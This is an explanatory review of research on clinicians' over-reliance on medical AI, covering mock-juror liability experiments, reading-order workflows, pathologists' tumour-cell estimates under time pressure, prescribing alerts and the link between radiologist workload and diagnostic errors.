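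In screening, the defence could cite an even more striking figure. If the same software read 10,000 mammograms, including 50 that showed cancer, it would flag 45 of the cancers and 995 healthy women, so about 96% of its alarms would be false.

Disclosing the AI's error rates made jurors more lenient towards radiologists, but it may not remove the incentive to agree with the AI. That incentive depends on how much more jurors blame a radiologist for missing something the AI found than for missing something the AI also missed. When jurors were given error rates, this difference fell from 22.9 points to 14.8 in the brain case, but stayed about the same in the cancer case (15.2 without error rates and 16.7 with them).

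### Which errors the incentive encourages

A radiologist who doubts an AI's finding of an abnormality can order another test or overrule the AI. Ordering the test protects her from being accused of ignoring the warning, but she faces a harsher jury if she overrules the AI and it was right. In *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird told Penn State that follow-up tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and make healthcare more expensive for everyone else.

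The incentive to go along with the AI is much weaker when its result is "normal". A radiologist who suspects cancer can say so in her report, which protects her from being accused of missing it. If she goes along with the AI and the patient does have cancer, jurors will blame her about as much as if she had worked without AI. Fear of juries could therefore cause some false positives, but it doesn't explain well why the Nottingham readers overlooked cancers when the AI marked nothing.

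The effect on any one decision may also be small. The radiologist in the earlier example regards a missed cancer as 40 times as bad for herself as an unnecessary scan, so she orders a scan whenever the chance of cancer is above 1 in 40, or 2.5%. Suppose the harm to her from a miss rises in proportion to the share of jurors who would side with the patient. By the figures for the cancer case, an AI result of "abnormal" then makes a miss about 48 times as bad as a scan, which lowers her threshold to 2.1%. A result of "normal" makes it 39 times as bad, which raises her threshold to 2.6%. The AI result would therefore change her decision only for patients whose chance of cancer is between 2.1% and 2.6%.

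That calculation assumes she knows how jurors would react. According to research reviewed in *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (Mansi and Riedl, 2025), doctors often misjudge their legal risk, and changes in the law do not necessarily change how risky they think their work is. A radiologist who overestimates the penalty for overruling AI would order more scans than the figures justify.

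### Being wrong with the AI or without it

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested a case missing from both of Bernstein's juror experiments, in which a doctor does something harmful because the AI recommended it. US adults read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose doctor consulted an AI before choosing her chemotherapy dose. The AI recommended either the standard 900 mg or an unusual 4,500 mg, and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

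Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new US participants, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts routinely appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide whether a doctor was negligent. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received, so each pair compares doctors who gave the same treatment and did the same harm. (The paper prints the physicians' rating of 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

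| Participants | Standard dose, AI had recommended it | Standard dose, AI had recommended the other | Unusual dose, AI had recommended it | Unusual dose, AI had recommended the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 (1,356) | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 (1,202) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German adults, 2023 (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

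For both doses, every group rated the doctor who followed incorrect AI advice as more reasonable than the doctor who overruled correct AI advice. This is the most direct evidence that deferring to AI can look safer even when the AI is wrong.

The advantage may be shrinking. Among US adults, it fell by about two thirds for either dose, from 1.22 points in 2020 to 0.42 points in 2023, although Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that the overall pattern held. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the two surveys may have reached different kinds of people, since they used different recruitment companies. The difference was statistically significant only for the unusual dose among German physicians, and only for the standard dose among German adults.

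Drug dosing also differs from reading a scan because a drug has a standard dose that most doctors would give, and participants rated doctors partly by whether they had followed it. With a scan, jurors mainly have to decide whether a careful radiologist would have seen the abnormality.

In all these experiments, the harm has already happened, but a doctor's legal risk also depends on how likely harm is, as Tobia and colleagues point out. If a doctor has good reason to think the AI is wrong, following it makes an injury more likely, and that can outweigh any leniency from a jury. Following the AI is therefore legally attractive mainly when the doctor is unsure.

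### Whether fear of lawsuits changes how clinicians use AI

Lawsuits are common over a radiologist's career, though any one image rarely leads to one. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the teleradiology company Virtual Radiologic, told Carey in *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* that the average radiologist can expect at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 examinations, or about every seven years. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an average payment of $344,197 in radiology cases from 2010 to 2025, and 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error.

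The effect of such fears on medical care in general is well established. According to the research that Mansi and Riedl review, doctors who worry about lawsuits practice defensive medicine, ordering more tests and referring more patients to specialists. Sánchez classifies the idea that AI makes this worse as a plausible hypothesis that nobody has tested.

The keep-or-delete experiment comes closest to a test, but its difference of about two readings is too small to settle the matter.

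Interviews show that doctors have such worries, but not what they do about them. Mansi and Riedl interviewed ten physicians about an imaginary AI that recommended drug doses. To avoid leading the answers, they asked about possible mistakes in general terms and didn't raise the law. The physicians worried that they or their colleagues might default to the AI's decision, but the reason they gave was the fast pace of hospital work. They were also unsure how to adapt their usual ways of limiting legal risk, such as their notes in the patient's record. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, an interview study about psychiatry, participants were wary of the legal risk when their assessment differed from the AI's.

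Legal theorists disagree about whether liability makes doctors rely more or less on AI. *Explainability matters* (2025) argues that liability rules give doctors an incentive to follow an opaque AI whether or not it is accurate. Mansi and Riedl raise the opposite possibility too, that doctors who expect to be blamed whatever the AI says will ignore it. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI's trust in humans* describes a similar argument from 2019, that because malpractice law protects doctors who follow standard care, they may use AI only to confirm what they already think. Fear of lawsuits could therefore make some doctors rely on AI too much and others too little, and a study that measured only the average effect might find none.

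At least one paper, *Radiologist burnout* (Parikh and Lexa, 2026), reports that some radiologists have changed their behaviour and now explain in their reports why they rejected an AI's false alarm. They still overrule the AI, but they spend extra time defending the decision, which Parikh and Lexa describe as a source of delay and resentment.

A simple experiment could directly test whether radiologists follow wrong AI advice more often after learning that jurors punish those who overrule a correct AI. Researchers could tell half of a group of radiologists about this, tell the other half nothing about jurors, and then give both halves the same wrong advice.

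### Reading the scan before seeing the AI's result

Bernstein and colleagues' second juror experiment, published in Nature Health in 2026, tested whether a different reading routine would reduce the blame placed on the radiologist. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the story that 282 adults read. A 50-year-old arrived at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. Doctors needed a CT scan to rule out bleeding before giving t-PA, a drug that can worsen it. The AI correctly flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient received the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

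In one version of the experiment, the radiologist read the scan once, with the AI's result already available. In the other, the radiologist read it first without AI and again after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion both times. According to the preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 mock jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient in the first version and 74 of 140 (52.9%) in the second (p = 0.0002). The difference is 21.8 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 points.

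The experiment had no version without AI, but 52.9% is close to the 56.3% who sided with the patient in the 2025 brain case when no AI was involved. Comparing the two experiments is risky because the participants differed, but it seems reasonable here because the version that resembled the earlier experiment gave nearly the same result (74.7% against 72.9%). Reading the scan first may remove most of the extra blame for overruling a correct AI.

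It is less clear why jurors judged the radiologist more harshly for a single reading. Carey suggests that they may see it as passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in that version overruled the AI. Jurors may instead have given credit for looking twice. To test whether it matters that the first look comes before the AI's result, the researchers would need a version in which the radiologist looks twice with the result on the screen both times.

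Jurors judged only a radiologist who stuck to a wrong opinion. The experiment did not include one who found the bleed unaided and then dropped the finding because the AI marked the scan as normal. In such a case, a record of the first reading would show that the radiologist had been right before changing their mind. If jurors punished this severely, recording first readings could discourage radiologists from following wrong advice, but it could also make them reluctant to change their minds when the AI was right.

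The effect of reading order on diagnostic errors is less certain than its effect on blame. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein says that reading order could probably improve performance but that this needs more research. The earlier experiment with computer-marked mammograms lends some support, since searching first reduced missed cancers overall. Reading first does not prevent over-reliance, however. Goddard's GPs answered before seeing any advice and still abandoned some right answers.

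Bernstein accepts that reading a scan twice takes longer than reading it once, though he gives no measurements, and he leaves each practice to weigh the delay against the legal protection. Reading the scan before seeing the AI's output was also the slower method in the review of lung-nodule software. A department that bought AI to get through more examinations would lose some of the time it hoped to save. Under that pressure, the first reading could become a quick formality, which might still impress a jury but would not make the diagnosis any more independent of the AI.

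Virtual Radiologic tries to avoid this problem by using AI only after the radiologist has signed the report. As Strong described the process to Carey, software compares the signed report with the AI's result. If they disagree, a second radiologist looks at the case and sends it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. Most examinations need no second look, and the AI can't influence the first reading. However, a correction may come too late in an emergency. A stroke patient could already have received t-PA by the time the second radiologist noticed the bleed.

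### Who is legally responsible now

Tacconelli and colleagues explain that a patient who sues for malpractice in the United States or Germany generally has to show that the doctor owed a duty of care, failed to meet it and thereby caused the injury. An American jury often decides between competing experts hired by the two sides, while a German court relies more on its own expert. The standard in both countries is what a competent physician would have done in the circumstances.

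Doctors remain the main target of such claims. According to *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, traditional legal doctrine places liability on clinicians, but AI makes it harder to divide responsibility among clinicians, hospitals and developers. Sánchez points out that a doctor might be liable for following a wrong recommendation or for ignoring a right one. Using AI is not yet customary in medicine, so a doctor is not negligent merely for working without it. If AI became part of standard care, ignoring it would be harder to defend.

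Patients can also make product-liability claims against manufacturers. *Explainability matters* reports that these claims are frequent in the United States and bring victims substantial compensation, but play a limited role in Europe, partly because litigation is expensive, especially when it involves complex technology.

The European Union's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk systems, which include most AI-enabled medical devices. The duty will not apply to these devices until 2 August 2028, because an amendment that took effect in July 2026 delayed it by a year, according to Sánchez. He also warns that a hospital could meet such a requirement by having a clinician countersign the AI's recommendation without examining it. This would make the clinician formally responsible but would not reduce over-reliance on the AI.

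European radiologists have disagreed about who should be responsible when an AI system causes harm. In an earlier survey of 675 members of the European Society of Radiology, cited by Parikh and Lexa, 41% expected the radiologist to be legally responsible and another 41% favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer. The survey did not test whether radiologists who expected to be solely liable checked AI results more carefully.

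Real malpractice cases could eventually show whether courts agree with the mock jurors, but they offer little guidance so far. Most claims settle outside the public record, and those that reach court take years, as Penn State notes. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article that Sánchez cites. Such a claim doesn't establish that the AI was wrong or that a clinician followed its advice.

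## Pathologists estimating tumour cells against the clock

Time pressure is easier to study than fear of a lawsuit because an experimenter can impose it with a clock. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, 25 of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They did this first alone and two weeks later with AI, each time with a ten-second limit on half of the images. Wrong AI advice led participants to abandon correct estimates equally often with and without the limit. The limit seemed to move their estimates closer to the AI's, but the experiment's design makes that effect hard to measure.

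### The task and the AI

A tumour sample also contains healthy cells, such as connective tissue and inflammatory cells. Before a laboratory analyses the tumour's DNA, a pathologist estimates the percentage of tumour cells, because each test needs a minimum share of tumour DNA. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells. Overestimates usually do more harm than underestimates, because if a sample has too few tumour cells, the test can miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment.

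Counting the cells would be more accurate, but it takes too long for routine work, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye. They often disagree, partly because the percentage refers to the number of cells and not the area they cover. Inflammatory cells are small, so a sample can look mostly tumour when most of its cells are not tumour cells.

The images came from three public collections of breast and bowel cancers. The AI was a working program that detected individual cells and calculated the percentage from them. The researchers had trained it on only one of the collections. It was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, so the participants saw a real system's mistakes instead of simulated ones. The screen showed the AI's percentage, an example of each cell type and optional coloured dots on all the cells the AI had detected.

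The researchers set the limit at ten seconds because that was the fastest person's average time in a pilot test. A bar shrank as the seconds passed, and the image blurred when three quarters of the time had gone. Participants could still answer after the time ran out. The researchers randomised whether participants started with the timed or the untimed images, but everyone did the unaided round first, as in the Nottingham study.

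### Accuracy and overturned correct readings

The table shows how far the estimates were from the true percentage on average, in percentage points.

| | No time limit | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Estimates were significantly more accurate with AI. The time limit added 1.7 points of error without AI and 0.5 with it, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46), so it is weak evidence that AI protects against the effects of hurry.

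Rosbach and colleagues used the 25% minimum for DNA sequencing to count overturned correct readings. An estimate was correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage. For example, if a sample had 35% tumour cells and a pathologist estimated 30% alone but 20% after the AI suggested 15%, this counted as an overturned correct reading.

The participants made 560 estimates with AI. In 67 of these, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line. Switching corrected an error 29 times and overturned a correct reading 38 times (about 7% of all estimates made with AI).

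On the question that decides whether a sample is suitable for sequencing, following the AI across the line therefore did more harm than good. The average error could still fall, because many improvements don't cross the line. Moving from 60% to 45% on a sample with 40% tumour cells is one example. (The counts leave out participants who moved away from the AI's side, so they don't give its total effect on these decisions.)

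The 7% rate depends on how often the AI was wrong, so its agreement with rates from other studies means little. Rosbach and colleagues note that it is within the range of 6% to 11% that Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found in other medical fields, and they take this as a sign that automation bias is fairly constant across settings. If the AI was on the wrong side of the line for four of the 20 images, 112 readings would have come with wrong advice. If the participants had been right on 84 of those when working alone, the 38 overturned readings would be 45% of the correct readings that wrong advice could have overturned. Among Goddard's GPs, wrong advice overturned about 5% of all answers but roughly a third of the right answers it could have overturned.

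Some of the 38 readings would probably have changed without AI. A pathologist who estimates 28% one day may estimate 23% for the same image two weeks later. The Nottingham study also lacked a group that read the images twice unaided, which would have shown how often this happens.

### How far an answer moves toward the advice

Counting overturned readings captures only the changes that cross the line. To measure smaller changes, researchers calculate the weight of advice:

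weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates 30%, the AI suggests 50% and the final answer is 40%, the weight of advice is (40 − 30) / (50 − 30) = 0.5. The pathologist moved halfway to the AI's figure. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely. A negative weight means moving away from the advice, and a weight above 1 means moving past it.

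The formula gives no result when the advice equals the first estimate, and odd results when the two are close. A pathologist who goes from 49% to 52% when the AI suggests 50% gets a weight of 3. To avoid this, Rosbach and colleagues divided the size of the change by the sum of that change and the remaining distance to the advice, which always gives a value between 0 and 1. The first example again gives 0.5, since 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5. But this version ignores the direction of the change. A pathologist who goes from 30% down to 20% when the AI suggests 50% scores 10 / (10 + 30) = 0.25, as if they had moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's suggestion.

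The average score was 0.51. In earlier research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, people typically moved about 30% of the way toward advice, while GPs assessing cancer risk gave an algorithm's advice a weight of 0.54.

Giving the AI's estimate about half the weight was reasonable on average in this experiment. Averaging two independent estimates of similar quality usually gives a better answer than relying on either one, and the AI's figure was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 readings and further from it in 234. Giving the AI that much weight does harm on images where it is badly wrong.

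### Anchoring and the regression

Anchoring is the tendency for a number that people have just seen to pull their own estimate toward it, even when the number is irrelevant. Rosbach and colleagues treated the AI's percentage as an anchor. To separate its pull from that of the participant's own judgment, they fitted a regression:

final estimate = constant + b₁ × first estimate + b₂ × AI estimate

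The coefficient b₂ measures how much the final estimate differs between readings that had the same first estimate but different AI figures. If b₂ is 0.44, an AI figure ten points higher goes with a final estimate 4.4 points higher. The coefficient b₁ is the equivalent measure for readings that had the same AI figure but different first estimates. The model also allows for some people generally estimating higher than others.

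| Readings included | First estimate (b₁) | AI estimate (b₂) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Time limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the first estimate | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the first estimate | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the AI's figure anchored the participants, who gave it almost as much weight as their own first estimate. Even when the AI's figure was less accurate than the participant's first estimate, it had a coefficient of 0.30. They infer that participants gave bad advice less weight but could not disregard it.

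These numbers probably overstate the AI's influence. Suppose the true percentage is 40%, a pathologist's first estimate is 30% and the AI suggests 45%. Two weeks later, the pathologist ignores the AI, re-examines the image and estimates 40%. The weight of advice is 10 / 15 = 0.67, even though the advice had no influence.

The regression has the same weakness. A reasonably good AI gives higher estimates for images with more tumour cells, and so does a pathologist who ignores it. Because the model does not include the true percentage, the AI's coefficient can partly reflect this similarity rather than the AI's influence. The coefficient would also be larger when the AI was closer to the truth, which is the pattern in the last two rows of the table.

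The problem is smaller if pathologists tend to repeat their own mistakes, since an unaided second estimate would then stay close to the first. They probably do to some extent, so part of the AI's influence is likely real.

After the two-week gap, participants had probably forgotten most of their first estimates. In the second round, the AI's figure was on the screen from the start, so they were using the AI as a concurrent reader and making a new estimate rather than revising an old one. Rosbach and colleagues say participants seemed reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their initial assessments, but the participants may not have known there was a contradiction.

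### What the time limit changed

Under the time limit, the average reliance score rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), and the AI's coefficient in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48. When the AI's estimate was ten points higher, the pathologist's final estimate therefore tended to be 4.8 points higher with the limit and 4.1 points higher without it.

This fits the common view that people under strain take mental shortcuts. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) cites research in which mental overload led to more errors and to "default thinking" instead of deliberate analysis. But giving the AI more weight under a time limit can also be sensible. The image blurred after seven and a half seconds, and the participants' own hurried estimates were somewhat less accurate, so it made sense to give the AI's figure more weight.

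The increase may also be partly due to the method. Participants seem to have seen the same images under the time limit in both rounds, so their first estimates for those images would also have been hurried. A hurried first estimate is less predictive of the same person's estimate two weeks later. The regression would therefore give it less weight and the AI more, even if participants used the AI no more than they did without a time limit.

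Results from earlier research on time pressure are mixed. Rosbach and colleagues cite an experiment in which people predicted students' performance with AI, and time pressure kept them closer to the AI's prediction. In other work outside medicine, time pressure reduced people's reliance on automation or had no effect on anchoring.

Pathologists overturned correct readings equally often with and without a time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates under each condition. With so few cases, the true rates could still differ by about four percentage points in either direction, so time pressure could have raised the rate from 7% to 11% without the experiment detecting it.

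In these cases, the final estimates were on average 27.8 points from the truth under the time limit, compared with 19.4 points without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe but not more common. They did not test the difference statistically, because there were too few cases. The individual errors varied so much that a simple test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.2, so the difference could well be due to chance.

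Greater reliance on the AI cannot explain most of the increase in error either. In the first report of the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) give average reliance scores for the overturned readings of 0.58 without a time limit and 0.65 with one. If the AI was wrong by 40 points, the extra weight of 0.07 would add about three points to the error, but the error rose by more than eight.

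### Experience and confidence

Participants also reported how long they had worked in the field and, after each estimate, rated their confidence. Rosbach and colleagues used these answers to predict the reliance score.

| Predictor | Change in reliance score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One step up in experience (under 5 years, 5–10, 10–15, over 15) | −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.02 |
| One point more confidence when working alone (five-point scale) | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.00 |
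| One point more confidence when using the AI | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.12 |

On these figures, someone with more than 15 years of experience would score 0.18 lower than someone with less than five, other things being equal. Only two of the 28 participants had less than five years of experience, so the estimate for beginners depends heavily on data from the other 26.

The score covers both right and wrong advice, so the lower score among experienced participants shows only that they stayed closer to their own first estimates. They may also have been more consistent between readings, which would lower the score even if they used the AI as much as others did. Resistance to bad advice was similarly hard to separate from skill in the mammography experiments.

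The link between reliance and confidence when working alone is weak (p = 0.050). It is plausible, since people who trust their own judgment have less reason to defer, but it could also reflect easier images, on which pathologists are both more confident and more likely to give the same answer twice.

Confidence while using the AI had the clearest link with reliance, but it may result from agreeing with the AI rather than cause reliance on it. A pathologist who thinks an image shows about 40% tumour cells and sees the AI suggest 40% will feel sure of the answer and also end up close to the AI. Participants rated their confidence only after answering, so this link is a poor basis for warning confident clinicians that they rely too much on AI. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without AI to 3.64 with it, which is reasonable because participants' answers also became more accurate.

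### When the AI confirms a mistake

Wrong advice can also leave an existing error in place. In false confirmation, a clinician's first judgment is wrong, the AI makes a similar mistake, and the clinician takes the agreement as support. Unlike a clinician who abandons a correct reading, this one would have been wrong anyway, but loses the benefit of a second opinion. In a study of ear infections cited by Rosbach and colleagues, almost no physicians changed a wrong diagnosis after an AI had confirmed it, and these cases made up two thirds of all errors.

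*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) examines false confirmation among pathologists. Its participants, images and average scores match those of the tumour-cell experiment, so it appears to be another analysis of the same readings rather than an independent test.

The researchers selected 216 readings in which the final estimate was more than five points from the truth and in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's figure and the final estimate were all too high or all too low. They then compared how far the first and final estimates were from the AI's figure. The coefficient relating these two distances was 0.61, so participants tended to end closer to the AI's figure when it had been closer to their own wrong first estimate. The coefficient was 0.65 without a time limit and 0.56 with one. The researchers had expected time pressure to strengthen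 false confirmation, but concluded that it seemed to weaken it.

At first this seems to conflict with the finding that time pressure increased reliance on the AI. The two results are compatible because they describe the same change in different ways. If a pathologist moves part of the way toward the AI, the coefficient measures the part of the gap that remains:

remaining gap = (1 − weight of advice) × original gap

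Take a first estimate of 30% and an AI figure of 50%, a gap of 20 points. With a weight of advice of 0.35, the pathologist moves seven points and 13 remain, which is 0.65 of the original gap. With a weight of 0.44, the pathologist moves 8.8 points and 11.2 remain, which is 0.56 of the gap. A fall in the coefficient from 0.65 to 0.56 is therefore what one would expect if participants gave the AI more weight under time pressure. (With the gaps defined as the paper prints them, the coefficient should be negative, so the researchers presumably reversed the sign of one of them.)

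Rosbach and colleagues suggest that pathologists with enough time may fall back on familiar ways of thinking and weigh up whether they agree with the AI, while those under time pressure may accept its advice whether or not it matches their own view. This psychological explanation could be true, but the coefficients could have arisen without it. The difference between 0.65 and 0.56 is also small enough to be due to chance.

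The researchers recognised that a participant who gave the AI the same weight every time would also produce a positive coefficient. They therefore compared wrong first estimates within 15 points of the AI's figure with those further away. The AI's coefficient was 0.60 when the two were close and 0.43 when they were far apart, while the first estimate's coefficient was 0.25 and 0.47 respectively. This suggests that agreement made the AI more persuasive, but the evidence is weak because the 0.60 has a standard error of 0.17, which is as large as the difference between the two AI coefficients.

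The researchers did not repeat this second comparison with and without the time limit. Only this comparison was designed to distinguish false confirmation from pathologists giving the AI's advice a constant weight, so we don't know whether time pressure weakens false confirmation.

Participants' confidence in their wrong answers was 3.87 out of 5 when the AI had been close to their first estimate, compared with 3.24 when it had not. If the same happens in practice, pathologists may be less likely to ask a colleague about the errors they share with the AI.

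### Mental load in electronic prescribing

Complicated cases and interruptions can also strain a clinician's attention. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the effects of both on 120 Australian medical students in their final two years. Each student used simulated hospital software to prescribe medicines for nine invented patients. In every case, one of the requested medicines was dangerous for that patient, and the student was supposed to leave it out.

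The software gave correct alerts in three cases, wrong alerts in three and no alerts in three. When its alerts were wrong, it failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one. The simple cases had three medicines and six pieces of information, and the complex ones had eight medicines and 17 pieces. In some simple cases, the software interrupted the student with a dose calculation. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and to always check them against the software's drug reference.

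| Type of case | Missed the dangerous medicine: no alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine: wrong alerts | Left out a safe medicine: no alerts | Left out a safe medicine: wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 45.8% | 79.2% | 3.3% | 69.2% |
| Simple, with interruption | 54.8% | 79.3% | 6.0% | 59.5% |
| Complex | 48.3% | 75.0% | 12.5% | 64.2% |

Correct alerts greatly reduced the share of students who missed the dangerous medicine, to about 8%. Wrong alerts greatly increased errors in all three types of case. But neither complexity nor interruptions significantly changed how often students made errors with wrong alerts. If anything, wrong alerts added slightly fewer errors in the complex and interrupted cases than in the simple ones, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

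The extra load may have been too light to matter. Without alerts, students missed the dangerous medicine nearly as often in simple cases as in complex ones. After an interruption, the half-finished prescription was still on the screen, so students could see where they had stopped. The interruption also appeared only if a student opened the drug information, and the researchers excluded cases where it did not appear. This removed some students who had not checked at all, mostly from the cases without alerts.

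How much students checked seems to have mattered more than how complex the case was. In *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019) found that students checked their prescriptions less when the software provided alerts, and that when the alerts were wrong, those who checked less made more errors. This is an association, and students who check carefully may also know more about medicines. Still, Lyell and colleagues sensibly conclude that designers should make checking easier without adding to the clinician's workload.

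Wrong advice caused errors in both the prescribing and pathology experiments, and strain did not make those errors clearly more frequent in either. The pathologists' estimates may have moved closer to the AI's under time pressure, but the prescribing experiment could not have detected such a shift, because students either prescribed a medicine or left it out. Goddard's GPs provide some further support, since they were less accurate alone on difficult cases than on moderately difficult ones, yet difficulty did not affect how often they made errors by following wrong advice.

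Divided attention may have more effect than time pressure or interruptions. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on automated systems, found that people become complacent about automation when other tasks compete for their attention at the same time. This happened to experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not prevent it. The pathologists had only one task, and the students dealt with an interruption before returning to their prescription. Neither group had to divide their attention as a radiologist does when answering the phone while reading a scan.

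### A countdown and a day's work

The pathologists worked online, in the artificial conditions usual for a reader study, and had no other views of the tissue. They came from the researchers' professional network, and people who volunteer for such a study may be more interested in AI than their colleagues. The example cells shown beside the AI's estimate may have increased their trust in it. Estimating a percentage also differs from searching for a tumour, because a pathologist can move an estimate partway toward the AI's but must either report a cancer or not.

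Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pressure in a pathology department comes from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. A pathologist with 50 samples left can spend five seconds on an easy one and three minutes on a hard one. The study's ten-second limit prevented this, and may have made people rely on the AI for hard images they would normally have examined for longer.

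However, the time limit applied to only ten images in each round, so someone who kept to it spent less than two minutes viewing them. That is enough to make people hurry but not to tire them. Evidence on fatigue would have to come from studies of daily volume and shift length.

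## High caseloads in reading rooms that use AI

Radiologists' caseloads have grown quickly. The on-call workload quadrupled between 2006 and 2020 at the hospital that Bruls and Kwee (2020) studied in *Workload for radiologists during on-call hours*. Radiologists probably make errors in a larger share of examinations on busy shifts, although the largest study of this is weaker evidence than it seems. AI can reduce the number of readings, at least in breast screening. Neither the studies of volume nor the screening studies measured whether a heavy caseload makes radiologists more likely to follow wrong AI advice.

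### Errors on busy shifts

In *Effect of Shift, Schedule, and Volume on Interpretive Accuracy*, Hanna, Lamoureux and colleagues (2018) used the 2015 records of a teleradiology practice, whose radiologists read scans remotely. Later reviews found serious faults in the first interpretation, called major discrepancies, in 4,294 of 2.9 million examinations (0.15%). Shifts with at least one major discrepancy averaged 119 examinations, compared with 68 for all shifts.

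This gap seems to show that high volume makes radiologists less accurate, but it would appear even if volume had no effect. Suppose a radiologist reads 20 scans on half of her days and 100 on the other half, and always errs on one scan in 100. She makes five times as many errors on the busy days simply because she reads five times as many scans. The average day has 60 scans, but the average error falls on a day with 87. When errors are rare and the error rate is constant, the size of this effect is approximately:

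average volume on shifts with an error = average volume + variance of volume / average volume

In Hanna's data, shifts averaged 67.6 examinations, with a standard deviation of 60.2. If the error rate per examination were constant, shifts with an error would average about 121 examinations. The observed average was 119, about what one would expect if busy radiologists were as accurate on each scan as others.

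The same problem affects a smaller Dutch study led by Kasalak, which Allegretto describes in *Could radiologist work overload cause diagnostic errors?* For 49 CT reports with errors, the study compared the radiologist's workload on the day of the error with that person's own daily average. The workload averaged 121% of that level (p = 0.008), though it was below average for 15 of the 49 errors. The p-value comes from a comparison with 100%, which is too low a baseline. A constant error rate predicts 109% if a radiologist's daily workload has a standard deviation of 30% of its average, and the full 121% if the standard deviation is 46%.

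A better approach is to divide the number of errors by the number of examinations. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues did this in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (2024) for CT and MRI scans of the brain and spine that 16 specialists read at an American academic hospital between 2014 and 2020. They found 643 errors, or 2.36 per 1,000 examinations, and grouped shifts by volume in several ways.

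| Grouping | Examinations per shift | Errors per 1,000 examinations | Odds ratio against the quietest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups | 11–19 | 1.34 | – |
| | 20–28 | 1.88 | 1.40 (p = 0.10) |
| | 29 or more | 2.60 | 1.94 (p < 0.001) |
| Four groups | 11–24 | 1.59 | – |
| | 25–66 | 2.44 | 1.54 (p < 0.001) |
| | 67–90 | 3.03 | 1.91 (p < 0.001) |
| | 91 or more | 2.07 | 1.30 (p = 0.25) |

The error rate on busy shifts was up to about twice the rate on quiet ones. (The paper describes the rate for 67 to 90 examinations, 3.03, as 226% higher than the rate for 19 or fewer, 1.34, but the correct figure is 126%.) Ivanovic and colleagues attribute the lower rate above 90 examinations to the small number of such shifts. They chose the boundaries between groups that gave the most statistically significant result, which tends to exaggerate the differences, so the general rise is more trustworthy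 than any particular boundary.

The researchers recommend limiting shifts to between 19 and 26 examinations. Most shifts in their study lasted nine hours or less, so the upper limit is about three examinations an hour. That is stricter than the Japanese guideline they cite, which allows four an hour, and the British one, which allows six CT or MRI scans an hour.

### How errors come to light, and which cases are hard

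All three studies counted only the errors that somebody later noticed. The Dutch study counted errors that a radiologist had corrected in an addendum to the original report, according to *Workload and Radiology Diagnostic Errors* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2023). Ivanovic's team also used addenda, and each neuroradiologist on duty reviewed three examinations picked at random by a computer. At least two colleagues, or the whole division, then checked every suspected error.

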